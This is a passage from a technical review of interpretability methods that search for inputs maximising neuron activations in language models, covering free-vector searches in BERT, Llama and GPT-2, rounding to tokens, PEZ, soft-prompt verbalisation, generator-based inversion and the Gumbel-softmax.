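The group experiment is still a useful check on the method because it shows that gradient ascent from a random start can get close to a particular word in BERT. A broken optimiser alone therefore does not explain the failure with single neurons. Baeumel and colleagues go further. They take the 67% as evidence that the method detects a word whenever a group encodes it, and conjecture that in the remaining cases the group did not encode the word. Without an independent way to tell which groups encode a word, that conjecture cannot be falsified. Groups of 250 randomly chosen neurons would make a useful comparison. If their optimised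 inputs also landed close to some word, we could infer little about a group from closeness.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. They read the 33-fold gap as a sign that word-based descriptions are unfaithful. This reading assumes that the input that activates a neuron most strongly is also the most informative. Baeumel and colleagues also object that the earlier method of Poerner and colleagues imposes the "strongest possible constraint and bias" by pushing the input towards one-hot vectors during the search.

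The claim about encoding does not follow from the gap alone. A neuron could respond only to "sofa", and a free search might still find a distant vector that activates it far more. How selectively a neuron responds across the 30,522 words would be more direct evidence. The exhaustive search computed each neuron's activation for every word, but the analysis uses only the highest one.

The choice of target also limits the result, since a layer could contain a word-like hidden unit even if none of its output coordinates looks like a word. BERT adds the block's output to the residual stream and then normalises all 768 coordinates together, so a 33-fold increase in one coordinate need not produce a 33-fold increase in what later layers receive from it.

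The discrete alternative is a single word without context, but BERT was trained on running text. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) had already studied the same model with whole sentences in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*. They ran 82 million sentences through bert-base-uncased and treated each coordinate of each layer's hidden state as a neuron. For each neuron, they averaged the coordinate over the tokens of each sentence, kept the 10,000 sentences with the highest averages, and searched these for common words and patterns.

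Some neurons in BERT have a clear theme. One in the sixth layer responds to sentences about the Olympics, with "olympics", "summer" and "games" among the most typical words. Another in the same layer responds most strongly to social media language such as "lol" and "haha". Of its top 10,000 sentences, 82.2% came from a collection of tweets that made up only about 2% of the corpus. A third responds most strongly to phrases like "going to have", a pattern that spans several words.

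A neuron that responds to a style of writing, or to a phrase, may have no single word that activates it strongly. In the test by Baeumel and colleagues, it would look like a neuron that does not respond to language. However, Oba and colleagues used the hidden state of the whole layer, averaged over a sentence, so their activations cannot be compared with the 1.28 and the 42.5. They also chose and named their examples by hand, and examples are weak evidence of how common such neurons are. Nobody knows how large the gap would be between the best sentence and an equally long series of free vectors. Baeumel and colleagues list longer inputs as future work.

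The search also had no regulariser, a term in the objective that penalises implausible inputs. Baeumel and colleagues accept that their vectors may be local peaks in a part of the space that no text reaches, like the noise that unconstrained searches produce in image networks. They tried some regularisers that pull the vector towards the region where words lie. Early results suggested that these bring the optimised inputs closer to words, but the paper gives no figures.

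Baeumel and colleagues do not report repeating the search from several random starts, which would help to settle the matter. If different starts led to the same vector for a given neuron, that vector would be a property of the neuron and would be worth explaining even if it resembled no word. If the vectors had nothing in common, the neuron would have many unrelated peaks, and the distance from any one peak to the nearest word would matter little.

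### Free searches in GPT-2 and Llama

No one appears to have replicated the BERT experiment, on BERT or on any later model. Most research, including that of Cardoso and colleagues, has moved to searches over real tokens. *ContextBench* (2025) describes soft prompting, which optimises free vectors instead of choosing words, as a partial success on smaller models, and recommends SAE latents as more precise targets than neurons. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) returns to continuous embeddings, in GPT-2 small, with inputs of 16 tokens. But it uses a closed-form calculation to map an internal representation back to the input, then measures how much evidence each position contributes, rather than searching for the input that maximises a neuron.

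The web article *Language Model Features* is the closest counterpart for decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. It reports free embedding searches on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Each search targets one coordinate of a transformer block's output, usually at five positions at once, and a matrix inverse is used to convert the optimised vectors back into tokens.

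At first sight the results are much tidier than BERT's. Neuron 2000 in the first block gives the word "called" five times, and neuron 2001 gives "Item" five times. The same words appear for the fourth and eighth blocks, and for the 13- and 30-billion-parameter models. *Language Model Features* takes this as a sign that Llama models of different sizes, and different layers of one model, learn the same features.

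But an untrained Llama gives the same words, even though its weights are random and none of its neurons can have learned to respond to "called". The procedure seems to return the token with the same number as the neuron, whatever the neuron does. For neuron 1, it returns the token that marks the start of a text, and for neuron 2, the token that marks the end. These are tokens 1 and 2 in Llama's vocabulary, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

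The residual stream could explain the part of this that comes from the search. The target is coordinate $j$ of the stream, which is the optimised embedding's own coordinate $e_j$ plus whatever the blocks have added. In Llama the blocks can add only a limited amount, but $e_j$ can grow without limit, so a long enough search will raise $e_j$ itself, in any layer and with any weights. This also fits the result of targeting neuron 2000 at only one position, where "called" appeared at that position and unrelated tokens filled the other four. It is less clear why the conversion back to tokens then picks token number $j$, but an error in that step seems more likely than a feature shared by random and trained networks. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this shortcut because they read $m_j$ before BERT adds it to the stream.

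*Language Model Features* also questions whether cosine similarity fairly measures whether a vector is close to a word, since cosines shrink as the number of dimensions grows. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 7B, the closest of 32,000 random directions would indeed have a cosine of about 0.065, less than half the chance level in BERT. A value such as 0.124 would be well above chance in Llama but is not in BERT.

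The GPT-2 results are more informative because the article compares them with an exhaustive search. For the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, trying all 50,257 tokens at a single position takes about two seconds. In the second, fourth and eighth blocks, the tokens that most activate the first three neurons are "ItemTracker", "watched" and "Peb". Gradient descent on the embedding led to "for", "im" and "G", and a version that compared the directions of the model's outputs led to punctuation marks and "qu", so neither method found the most activating tokens. This agrees with the mismatch in BERT, but it covers only a handful of neurons, and the article doesn't give the activation values needed to calculate the gap in activation.

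In decoder-only models, a free search that adds up a neuron's activation over a whole text will tend to make most of its changes to the opening vectors, even if the neuron doesn't respond more strongly to the start of a text. This is because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. With three positions, the first input affects three activations, the second two and the third one, so the first has the largest effect on the total if each influence is equally strong. *Language Model Representations and Features*, from the same website, describes an experiment that placed GPT-2's layers inside an image model, with continuously adjustable patches of a picture in place of tokens. Maximising one neuron at all positions changed the first patches most and left much of the rest untouched, especially for neurons in early layers.

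## Turning an optimised vector back into words

A free search produces one vector per position, and reading the result as text requires choosing a token for each. Nearest-token rounding chooses the token whose embedding is closest. When Baeumel and colleagues did this for single neurons in BERT, they got lists of unrelated words. A neuron might really respond to such words, so a better test is to run the rounded text through the model and measure the neuron's activation.

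The closest word also depends on how closeness is measured. Researchers have used distance, angle and dot product, and these can pick different words. Take the neuron $2e_1 + e_2$ again, with the words $A = (1, 0)$ and $D = (0, 3)$. A free search limited to length 3 ends at about $(2.7, 1.3)$. The closest word by distance and by angle is A, which gives an activation of 2, but the closest by dot product is D, which gives 3. For a linear neuron, the dot product always picks the word with the highest activation, because the optimum points along the neuron's weights $w$, so ranking words by their dot product with it is the same as ranking them by activation. If the model first rescales its inputs to a common length, the angle is the right measure. For neurons deeper in the network, none of the three is guaranteed to pick the word with the highest activation.

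### Why the activation drops

At a peak the gradient is zero, so moving the input by a small amount $\delta$ changes the activation by about

$$f(e^* + \delta) - f(e^*) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta H \delta^\top,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Rounding keeps $\delta$ as short as it can at each position but ignores $H$, which determines how much a move in each direction costs. $H$ also has entries that link different positions, so errors at two positions can add up or cancel.

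For example, suppose each position holds a single number, the vocabulary consists of the tokens 0 and 1, and the neuron computes $1 - (x + y - 1.2)^2$. An unconstrained search may stop at $(0.6, 0.6)$, where the activation is 1. Rounding each position separately gives $(1, 1)$, with an activation of 0.36. The pair $(1, 0)$ gives 0.96, because the errors from rounding one number up and the other down nearly cancel.

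In real models, $\delta$ isn't small. BERT's optimised inputs have an average cosine of 0.124 with their closest words, and two vectors of equal length with that cosine are 1.32 times their length apart. Rounding over such a distance replaces the vector with a mostly unrelated one, and the curvature at the peak no longer predicts much.

### Free vectors and real tokens on the same task

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, compared free vectors, real tokens and rounded vectors on the task of making a chat model answer English questions in German. Akar optimised the inputs to match target activations, not to maximise one neuron. The thesis first built a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, by subtracting the average activations on English question-and-answer pairs from those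 on their German counterparts. Akar then ran each test question through the model while adding $\alpha$ times this vector, and recorded the resulting activations $t_{\ell,p}$ as targets. Here $\ell$ ranges over four layers in the middle and later parts of the network, and $p$ over the positions of the fixed tokens that the chat template puts between the user's message and the answer.

The search then looks for a suffix $s$ to the question $x$ that produces the same activations without the steering vector:

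$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{p} \big\| a_{\ell,p}(x \,\|\, s) - t_{\ell,p} \big\|^2 .$$

One version optimised 20 free vectors by gradient descent for 150 steps. The other searched over 20 real tokens for 250 steps, with 512 candidate suffixes per step. An answer to one of the 30 test questions counted as a success if a language detector labelled it German and it did not just repeat itself.

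| Model | Strength α | Free vectors | Real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.0 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

Akar then rounded each free vector to the token with the highest cosine similarity, and none of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer. Akar doesn't state the model or the strength used for this test. In every setting, though, the token search found suffixes of real tokens that worked on at least half of the questions, so rounding failed even though working suffixes existed.

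The gap of 43 percentage points for Gemma at strength 1.0 is harder to interpret because it includes both what real tokens cannot do and what the token search failed to find. When Akar repeated the search with higher numerical precision, success rose from 53.3% to 70.0%. According to the thesis, this rise is within the variation between random seeds. If so, a good part of the gap to 96.7% may also be noise or bad luck in the search.

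For Qwen at strength 2.0, the order is reversed, and free vectors did worse than real tokens. Many of the answers from free vectors were empty. Akar suspects that the steering vector was too strong and pushed the activations to values from which the model could not produce text. If so, the free vectors did worse because they matched the target too well, while real tokens fell short of it and stayed in a range where the model still worked. Adding the steering vector directly to Qwen at this strength would test this explanation, but Akar did this only for Gemma, which then answered in German 90% of the time.

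### Penalising distance from real embeddings

One repair is to keep the vectors close to real tokens during the search, so that rounding has less to undo. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, did this to find prompts that make a language model produce a chosen completion. (The post is better known for its other half, on strange tokens that make GPT-2 and GPT-3 malfunction.) They also scaled the embeddings to a common length and kept the search there, which worked better. For a neuron, a simple version of the penalised objective is

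$$f(e) - \lambda \min_i \|e - t_i\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of leaving the vocabulary.

In theory, this works perfectly for a linear neuron. Near any token $t$, the objective $w \cdot e - \lambda \|e - t\|^2$ peaks at $e = t + w/2\lambda$, with a value of $w \cdot t + \|w\|^2/4\lambda$. The last term is the same for every token, so the highest peak is near the token that activates the neuron most, and rounding recovers that token.

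Gradient ascent may never reach the highest peak. With words A and D, the neuron $2e_1 + e_2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalised objective has a peak near A, at $(2, 0.5)$, and a higher one near D, at $(1, 3.5)$. A search that starts near A stops at the lower peak. That peak disappears only when $\lambda$ falls below 0.1, and the search can then move on to D. A strong penalty therefore tends to return a token near the starting point, while a weak one lets the vectors drift away from the vocabulary. Annealed relaxations address this by making the input more token-like as the search goes on.

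For deeper neurons, a worse problem is that a vector can be close to a token and still affect the model very differently. The best evidence comes from soft prompts, which are free vectors trained to make a frozen model perform a task when placed next to its input. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) asked whether the words nearest to a soft prompt indicate anything about the task. They trained prompts for five text classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, penalising each prompt's distance from a text unrelated to its task. They used 62 such texts, some of them instructions for other tasks and some random sentences from the Pile.

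On four of the five tasks, the rounded prompts overlapped with the irrelevant text by 94% to 98% on average, while accuracy fell by 2% or less relative to prompts without the penalty. In sentiment classification of film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. The fifth task, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, had 86% overlap and a 2.3% drop. After rounding, then, a prompt that classifies sentiment might read as an instruction to do something else.

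Khashabi and colleagues searched for such prompts deliberately, so their result shows that a vector's neighbouring words are not a reliable guide to what it does, but not that an ordinary search lands on misleading text. Longer prompts and larger models made the mismatch easier to produce, and with only four positions the overlap stayed below 60%. This would make sense if the mismatch comes from having many numbers to adjust. A prompt of 14 vectors in GPT-2 Large has 17,920, and a search can change many of them while each vector stays closest to its original token. *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* found the same thing in models that combine images and text, where small changes to the embeddings of any prompt could make a model generate or detect an arbitrary subject.

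A distance penalty therefore controls the wrong quantity, or at least not the most important one. The search can keep the vector close to a word and still rely on the small remaining difference between them.

### Taking the gradient at the rounded point

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoid this by never letting the model see anything except real tokens. Their method, PEZ, keeps a free vector $e$ for each position but rounds it before every evaluation. Written for raising an activation, one step is

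$$e' = \text{nearest token to } e, \qquad g = \nabla f(e'), \qquad e \leftarrow e + \eta\, g .$$

PEZ computes the gradient at the real token's embedding $e'$ but applies the update to the free vector $e$. At the end, it rounds $e$ once more and returns the resulting tokens.

Wen and colleagues explain that a simpler scheme, which rounds $e$ and continues from the rounded point, easily gets stuck. For example, if the tokens are 0 and 1, the search starts at 0, and each step adds 0.1, then every step is rounded back to 0. PEZ keeps the unrounded value, which reaches 0.6 after six steps and rounds to 1. Wen and colleagues took this trick from researchers who train neural networks with binary weights.

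The free vector in PEZ is best understood as a running total of gradients, and it need not be a good input itself. No step is certain to improve the rounded text, because the gradient at one token provides little information about a distant token. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), a later comparison of optimisers, ran PEZ for 3,000 steps and kept the best prompt from the whole run.

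Wen and colleagues mainly tested PEZ by recovering prompts from pictures. They used CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions into one space, and searched for eight tokens whose caption vector pointed the same way as the picture's. They then generated new pictures from the tokens with Stable Diffusion and used a larger CLIP model to compare them with the original. On one collection of web images, PEZ scored 0.697, while eight free vectors, optimised without rounding, scored 0.408. The free vectors also did worse on the other three collections, even though the generator and the CLIP model used in the search share a text encoder. Optimising the free vectors seems to have raised the CLIP score in ways that did not make the generated pictures more like the original.

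The recovered prompts mix gibberish and emoji with useful words. One for a night scene contains "milkyway" and "campfire", the scene's two main elements. That is more readable than anything rounding produced for a single BERT neuron, but a picture is a much richer target than a neuron, and Wen and colleagues were not trying to explain neurons.

### Asking the model what the vector means

Two write-ups on the same website try to read soft prompts without rounding them to tokens. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) optimises four free vectors to imitate the effect of the instruction "Be concise." on Gemma 3 4B. The vectors closed 97% of the gap between the model's normal output and its output with the instruction. Their nearest tokens were "London" and fragments of Bengali, Chinese and Korean, all at a cosine similarity of about 0.09, which is roughly the chance level for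 this model.

The model could not describe the vectors well either. When the experimenters asked it what the instruction at the start of the message meant, one answer mentioned conciseness, and others were "Rewrite." or something about continuing the text. A prompt for answering in Spanish produced descriptions in Spanish, so the model followed the vectors instead of describing them. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, an earlier account of the work, adds that ordinary soft prompts for Spanish activate few or none of the expected SAE latents.

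Training the vectors inside a sentence changed this. The experimenters put them in the blank of phrases such as "Be ___." and "You should ___.", switching between phrases so that the vectors would suit all of them. The new vectors closed 99% of the gap, and the model described them as "Be concise." or close variants. They also overlapped more with the real instruction inside the network. Of the 532 SAE latents that the instruction activates in one middle layer, the ordinary soft prompt shared 5 and the new one shared 36, which is still only 7%.

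The descriptions need checking, however, which can be done by running each one as an ordinary prompt and comparing the effects. For a third prompt, which imitated a steering vector for brooding literary prose, the model suggested "Emulate J.G. Ballard", which fits, but also the voice of "Iaeb Jagthos", who does not exist. It is unclear whether this method would work for a vector that maximises one neuron. The vectors here imitated instructions, or at least a recognisable style, so the model had something to describe, but a neuron's optimum may have no such content.

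### Training a generator to write the text

A different approach gives up on converting vectors and trains a second language model to write text with the desired effect. *InverseScope*, by Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It starts from an activation $\hat z$ that some text has produced inside a model, and looks for other texts $x$ whose activations $z(x)$ are close to it:

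$$P(x; \hat z) \propto k\big(d(z(x), \hat z)/\epsilon\big).$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $\epsilon$ sets how small it must be to count as close, and $k$ decreases as the distance grows. If $\hat z$ came from "John is a doctor" and the generator returns "Mary is a doctor" and "Alice is a doctor", the activation probably encodes the profession but not the name.

Trying random texts would almost never hit the target in a space of thousands of dimensions, so Luo and colleagues train GPT-2 small to write suitable ones. They first fine-tune it on the kind of text under study. Then they freeze it and add control layers, which feed the target activation into its internal state $u_i$ at each position $i$:

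$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \tanh(q_i \cdot k)\, v .$$

The vector $q_i$ depends on $u_i$, while $k$ and $v$ depend on $\hat z$, so the generator can use the target more at some words than at others. The generator is trained on pairs of a text and its activation, with some noise added to the activation. Without the noise, it memorised which text belonged to which activation and returned the original text.

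Since every output is real text, it can be run through the model to measure how close it comes to the target. Luo and colleagues did this for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On average, 3.5% of the generated texts missed the target region, compared with 10.2% for *InversionView* (2024), the method they build on. For the most difficult head, 31.7% missed, compared with 60.5% for *InversionView*.

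They then measured how often the generated texts kept a given property of the original. The five heads with the highest rates for the name of the person who receives the drink were ones that earlier research had identified as handling that name. In Gemma-2-2B, the method also identified properties of entities, such as the language spoken in a city, more accurately than SAE latents did at every layer. The comparison somewhat favours the generator, which had learned to write only the benchmark's type of sentence, but Luo and colleagues also tested an SAE trained on the same data, and it was less accurate than the generator too.

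The 2025 version of *InverseScope* works reliably only for texts of a few dozen tokens, and a person still has to guess which property to test. According to its conference abstract, *InverseScope* now extends to models with 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike its training data. But it can only reproduce existing activations, and a researcher who wants to maximise a neuron's activation has no target to give it, except perhaps the activation from the corpus passage that activates the neuron most strongly.

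*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its generator, a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B, takes any direction $v$ in the residual stream as input. After initial training on existing text, reinforcement learning rewards the generator for text whose activations have a high cosine with $v$. This is close to activation maximisation for a hidden unit without a gate because, if normalisation only rescales the residual stream, the unit's input depends only on the cosine between the stream and the unit's weights, adjusted for the learned gains.

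On activations from unseen passages, the best of 64 generated texts reached an average cosine similarity of 0.87 after the mean activation was subtracted, against 0.60 for the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The generated texts were slightly more predictable to a separate language model than the original passages. The generator also beat two token searches. One of them, the method of Thompson and colleagues, took 280 times as much processor time per target. That comparison excludes the time spent training the generator, so the generator saves time overall only when it is used on many targets.

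Eight generated texts were enough to activate 89% of the unseen SAE latents, and in 30% of cases they exceeded the highest activation in the corpus. The method never activated 6.5% of the latents. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe the latents, it did worse with the generated texts than with corpus passages. This may be partly because the generated texts have low diversity, which the researchers list among the method's weaknesses.

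## Softened one-hot vectors and the Gumbel-softmax

Rounding at the end of a free search fails because nothing keeps the vectors near words during the search. In a three-page workshop paper, Poerner and colleagues proposed an input that starts as a blend of many words and gradually turns into real ones during the search. They first tried a plain search over embeddings, which found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the closest real word. This was about twice the figure for BERT, but the vectors were still far from any word.

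### Weights that sum to one

The next step was to optimise the weights $x$ over the vocabulary, with the embedding matrix $M$ frozen. Without constraints, these weights can produce any embedding at all, so this search leaves the vocabulary as easily as the first one did. A softmax removes most of that freedom. It turns the weights $x_v$ at a position into positive numbers that sum to 1,

$$p_v = \frac{e^{x_v}}{\sum_w e^{x_w}},$$

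and the model receives the average embedding $pM$. The search still adjusts $x$ by gradient ascent. When it ends, Poerner and colleagues read off the word with the largest weight at each position.

That word may activate the neuron very little by itself. For the neuron that computes the smaller of two coordinates, the words $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$ each give an activation of 0, and their equal mixture gives 0.5. A third word, $C = (0.4, 0.4)$, gives 0.4. The softmax search settles on the equal mixture of A and B because it gives the highest activation. The top word is then A or B, which gives 0 by itself, even though C would give 0.4.

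### Noise and a falling temperature

To push the weights towards a single word, Poerner and colleagues turned to the Gumbel-softmax. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, had developed it for training neural networks that make random choices among discrete options, and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) introduced the same technique independently. It replaces the weights $p$ with

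$$y_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_w \exp\big((\log p_w + g_w)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_v = -\log(-\log r_v),$$

where each $r_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The first term, $\log p_v$, equals $x_v$ minus a constant that is the same for every word. The constant cancels in the fraction, so the search still controls the input through $x$.

The second term, $g_v$, is Gumbel noise, which makes the choice of word random. If one picked the word with the highest $\log p_v + g_v$, each word would be chosen with probability exactly $p_v$. This is because $-\log r_v$ has the same distribution as the waiting time, in minutes, for a random event that happens once a minute on average. Dividing it by $p_v$ gives the waiting time for an event that happens $p_v$ times a minute on average, and the word with the highest $\log p_v + g_v$ is the one with the shortest wait. The probability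 that a word's event comes first is proportional to its rate, $p_v$, and equals $p_v$ because the rates sum to 1.

The temperature $\tau$ determines how much of the weight goes to the winner. Suppose the search has reached $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ for the words A, B and C, and the noise is $g = (-0.2, 0.9, 0.1)$. The sums $\log p_v + g_v$ are $-0.89$, $-0.30$ and $-1.51$, so B wins this draw although A has the largest $p$.

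| Temperature | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Activation of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.332 | 0.374 | 0.294 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 0.539 | 0.162 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

At a temperature of 5, the model receives nearly equal parts of all three words, whatever the noise. At 0.1, it receives almost pure B, and with different noise it would usually receive almost pure A or C.

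This changes what the search is maximising. As the temperature approaches zero, each draw becomes a real word, and the average activation over many draws approaches

$$\sum_v p_v\, f(t_v),$$

where $t_v$ is the embedding of word $v$. In the example this is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, since only C activates the neuron. An average of activations on real words cannot exceed the highest of them, so the search gains nothing by mixing, and the best it can do is move all the probability to C. The same holds for several positions, where the average runs over sequences of real words.

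Lowering the temperature without noise gives no such guarantee. In $\text{softmax}(x/\tau)$, halving $x$ cancels the effect of halving $\tau$, so a search could in principle keep the same mixture of A and B at any temperature. Adding noise prevents this because dividing by a small $\tau$ also magnifies the random differences between words.

Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature, even though a low one gives the right objective, because at low temperatures the gradient varies widely from draw to draw. At high temperatures the gradient is steady but belongs to inputs that are far from one-hot, so they anneal, gradually lowering the temperature to a small value above zero. They kept the temperature at 1 for one of their tasks, however, and *The Concrete Distribution* found that annealing made no important difference. But the networks in both papers were still in training and could adapt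 to blended inputs, whereas a frozen language model has learned only from real tokens, and the search must end with a sentence.

Jang and colleagues also describe a "straight-through" version. It gives the network the winning option as an exact one-hot vector, much as PEZ does with tokens, but computes the gradient as if the input had been the soft weights $y$. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, a generative model with multi-way choices did somewhat worse with this version than with the soft one, with a loss of 107.8 against 101.5.

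### Five-word inputs for a model of image captions

Poerner and colleagues tested this on their own implementation of Imaginet. The model turns each word into a vector of 1,024 numbers and passes it to two recurrent networks with 1,024 hidden units each. One is a language model that predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the sentence describes. They trained both on 566,435 captions from a public collection of photographs.

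The experiment compared five ways to find the five-word input that most strongly activates each of 160 randomly chosen output units: corpus search, and gradient ascent on embeddings, free weights, softmax weights and Gumbel-softmax weights. Each method's score was the activation produced by the real words it returned, so a method got no credit for a mixture of words whose high activation disappeared when it was converted to real words.

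Only the Gumbel-softmax beat corpus search. Its advantage was very consistent, with $t$-statistics of 23.5 for the visual network and 33.6 for the language model. A $t$-statistic also grows with the number of neurons tested. If each test covered 160 neurons, the average gain was about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the gains in the visual network and 2.7 times in the language model. The Gumbel-softmax also beat corpus search on the hidden layers, where the targets were groups of units that tend to be active together.

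The examples give an idea of the size of the gain:

| Output unit | Best five words in the corpus | Activation | Best five words from the Gumbel-softmax | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual unit 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |
| Language model, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
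| Language model, "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| Language model, "left" | a giraffe looks to its | 10.64 | fest stares stares to their | 13.22 |

The misspellings come from Imaginet's vocabulary. Across the seven pairs that Poerner and colleagues print, the activation ratio ranges from 1.16 to 1.43. Baeumel and colleagues later measured a much larger gap in BERT, 33-fold, but their optimised inputs were free vectors, while both inputs in each of Poerner and colleagues' pairs consist of real words.

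The "race" unit shows what optimisation can add to a corpus search. The top corpus result points to horse races, while the optimised input also contains a word for motorbikes. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to both kinds of racing. This is plausible for a unit that predicts the word "race", but the activation of 13.32 is for all five words together, so it doesn't show how much "motocycles" contributed. Looking beyond the first corpus result might also have revealed the motorbikes.

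### What the inputs suggested about syntax

In the visual network, the optimised inputs rarely contain function words such as "a", "and" or "in". Corpus search gave a different impression because captions are sentences, which nearly always contain function words. Poerner and colleagues infer that the visual network responds only to content words.

The input for visual unit 315 suggests a slightly weaker reading, in which function words contribute less than the alternatives but may still contribute something. The best corpus passage uses two of its five places for "a" and "and", while the optimiser filled all five with content words, most of them for food. Even if a function word raised the activation a little, the optimiser would choose "calzone" if that raised it more.

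The optimised inputs for the language model sometimes end in a grammatical phrase leading to the predicted word, as in "under an [umbrella]" and "stares to their [left]", though the words before that phrase are jumbled. The optimiser could have used any words in the vocabulary, yet the last two input words in both examples are function words, and "an" is the form that "umbrella" requires. Poerner and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model has learned some syntax, as Imaginet's designers had suggested in 2017.

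It is evidence that word order near the end affects these units. It is less clearly evidence of syntax, because "under an umbrella" must be a common phrase in photo captions, and a simple table of frequent word sequences would also predict "umbrella" after "under an". Testing phrases that are grammatical but rare in captions would help separate the two explanations.

### An unreliable search in BERT

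Bäuerle and Wexler, of Ulm University and Google, tried the method on BERT two years later. To help the search, they started it from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most. Their article doesn't specify which of BERT's internal numbers they call a neuron.

The results were unpredictable. For some neurons the search found a sentence with a high activation, but for others it could not get back to the activation of the starting sentence. Changing a single word worked more often than changing the whole sentence, but not always. The search failed completely when it could also alter BERT's two marker tokens. In one successful run, the activation rose 31%, from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly became gibberish. The article gives no success rates.

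Softening can erase the initial sentence at the very first step, which may be why starting from such a good one didn't help more. For a token to hold half of the weight at its position, its $x$ must exceed that of the other 30,521 tokens by about $\tau \log 30{,}521$, or 10.3 times the temperature. With a much smaller lead, the input starts close to the average of the whole vocabulary. Keeping the best real sentence found during the run would at least prevent the final result from being worse than the start.

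To find out what was going wrong, Bäuerle and Wexler recorded the neuron's activation at every step, both for the current mixture and for the mixture's top-weighted tokens. Early on, the mixture's activation was much higher. The two activations converged as the temperature fell, which is the purpose of annealing, but they could converge at a low value.

### How annealing discarded the best word

In one run, Bäuerle and Wexler allowed the search to change only one word, and then tried every token in the vocabulary at that position. "Hands" activated the neuron most. Partway through the search, "hands" had a very low weight, and none of the tokens with high weights were among those that activated the neuron most. By the end, the search had narrowed to the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly.

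The three-word example shows how this can happen. At a high temperature, a mixture of A and B gives 0.5 and C gives 0.4, so the gradient moves weight away from C. Once the temperature has fallen, C is the best choice and neither A nor B is useful, but C has almost no weight left.

The formula for the gradient shows why C cannot easily come back. With the current mixture $e = yM$, raising the number $x_v$ for a word changes the activation at the rate

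$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v} = \frac{y_v}{\tau}\; \nabla f(e) \cdot (t_v - e).$$

The last factor estimates whether moving from the mixture towards word $v$ would help. The formula multiplies this estimate by $y_v$, the weight the word already has, so a word with almost no weight gets almost no gradient, however much it would help.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a numerical example of this effect. It softens the input of FinBERT, a financial version of BERT with the same vocabulary size, by giving the original token a value of 20 and every other token 0. The original token then has 99.994% of the weight, and each other token has about two billionths. The paper reports that the derivatives of the softmax are vanishingly small at this point.

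With Gumbel noise, a discarded word can still return by winning a draw, but it wins only about as often as its probability $p_v$. A word with a probability of one in a billion will in practice never win. Bäuerle and Wexler write the method as $\text{softmax}(x/t)$, where $t$ is the temperature, and don't mention noise. If they left the noise out, "hands" had even less chance of returning than in the method of Poerner and colleagues.

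### A peak without a slope around it

The second diagnosis concerned the neuron that responded strongly to "for" but not to tokens with similar embeddings. None of those tokens would have ranked among its thirty most activating tokens.

This is a problem for any search that follows a gradient. From a mixture $e$ some distance away, the gradient estimate of the benefit of moving towards "for" is $\nabla f(e) \cdot (t_{\text{for}} - e)$. The estimate for a neighbouring token $w$ differs by $\nabla f(e) \cdot (t_{\text{for}} - t_w)$, which is small when the two embeddings are close. The estimates for "for" and its neighbours are therefore about equal, although their real activations are very different. The gradient can lead the search towards a group of similar words but helps little in finding the one exceptional word among them. Cardoso and colleagues describe a similar "needle-in-a-haystack"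 problem for SAE latents that respond to a single token.

Imaginet's output units look much easier in this respect. The best input for one visual unit was a list of related foods, and the best input for "race" contained both "horsed" and "horseback". If many words with similar embeddings raise a unit's activation, the activation for a mixture of them is a good guide to the activation for each word, and it matters little which word the search keeps.

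Bäuerle and Wexler attribute the contrast to BERT being a much more complex model. But the two studies also differ in the kind of target, the length and starting point of the input, and possibly the use of noise, and no one seems to have varied these one at a time. The failure in BERT is therefore strong evidence that the Gumbel-softmax does not work reliably in the form they used, but only weak evidence that it cannot work in transformers.

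### Why recovering a whole layer is easier

Bäuerle and Wexler then used the same search to match all the activations of one layer. They ran a sentence through BERT and saved that layer's activations. Starting from a random sentence of the same length, they minimised the difference between its activations and the saved ones. This worked comparatively well, especially for early layers.

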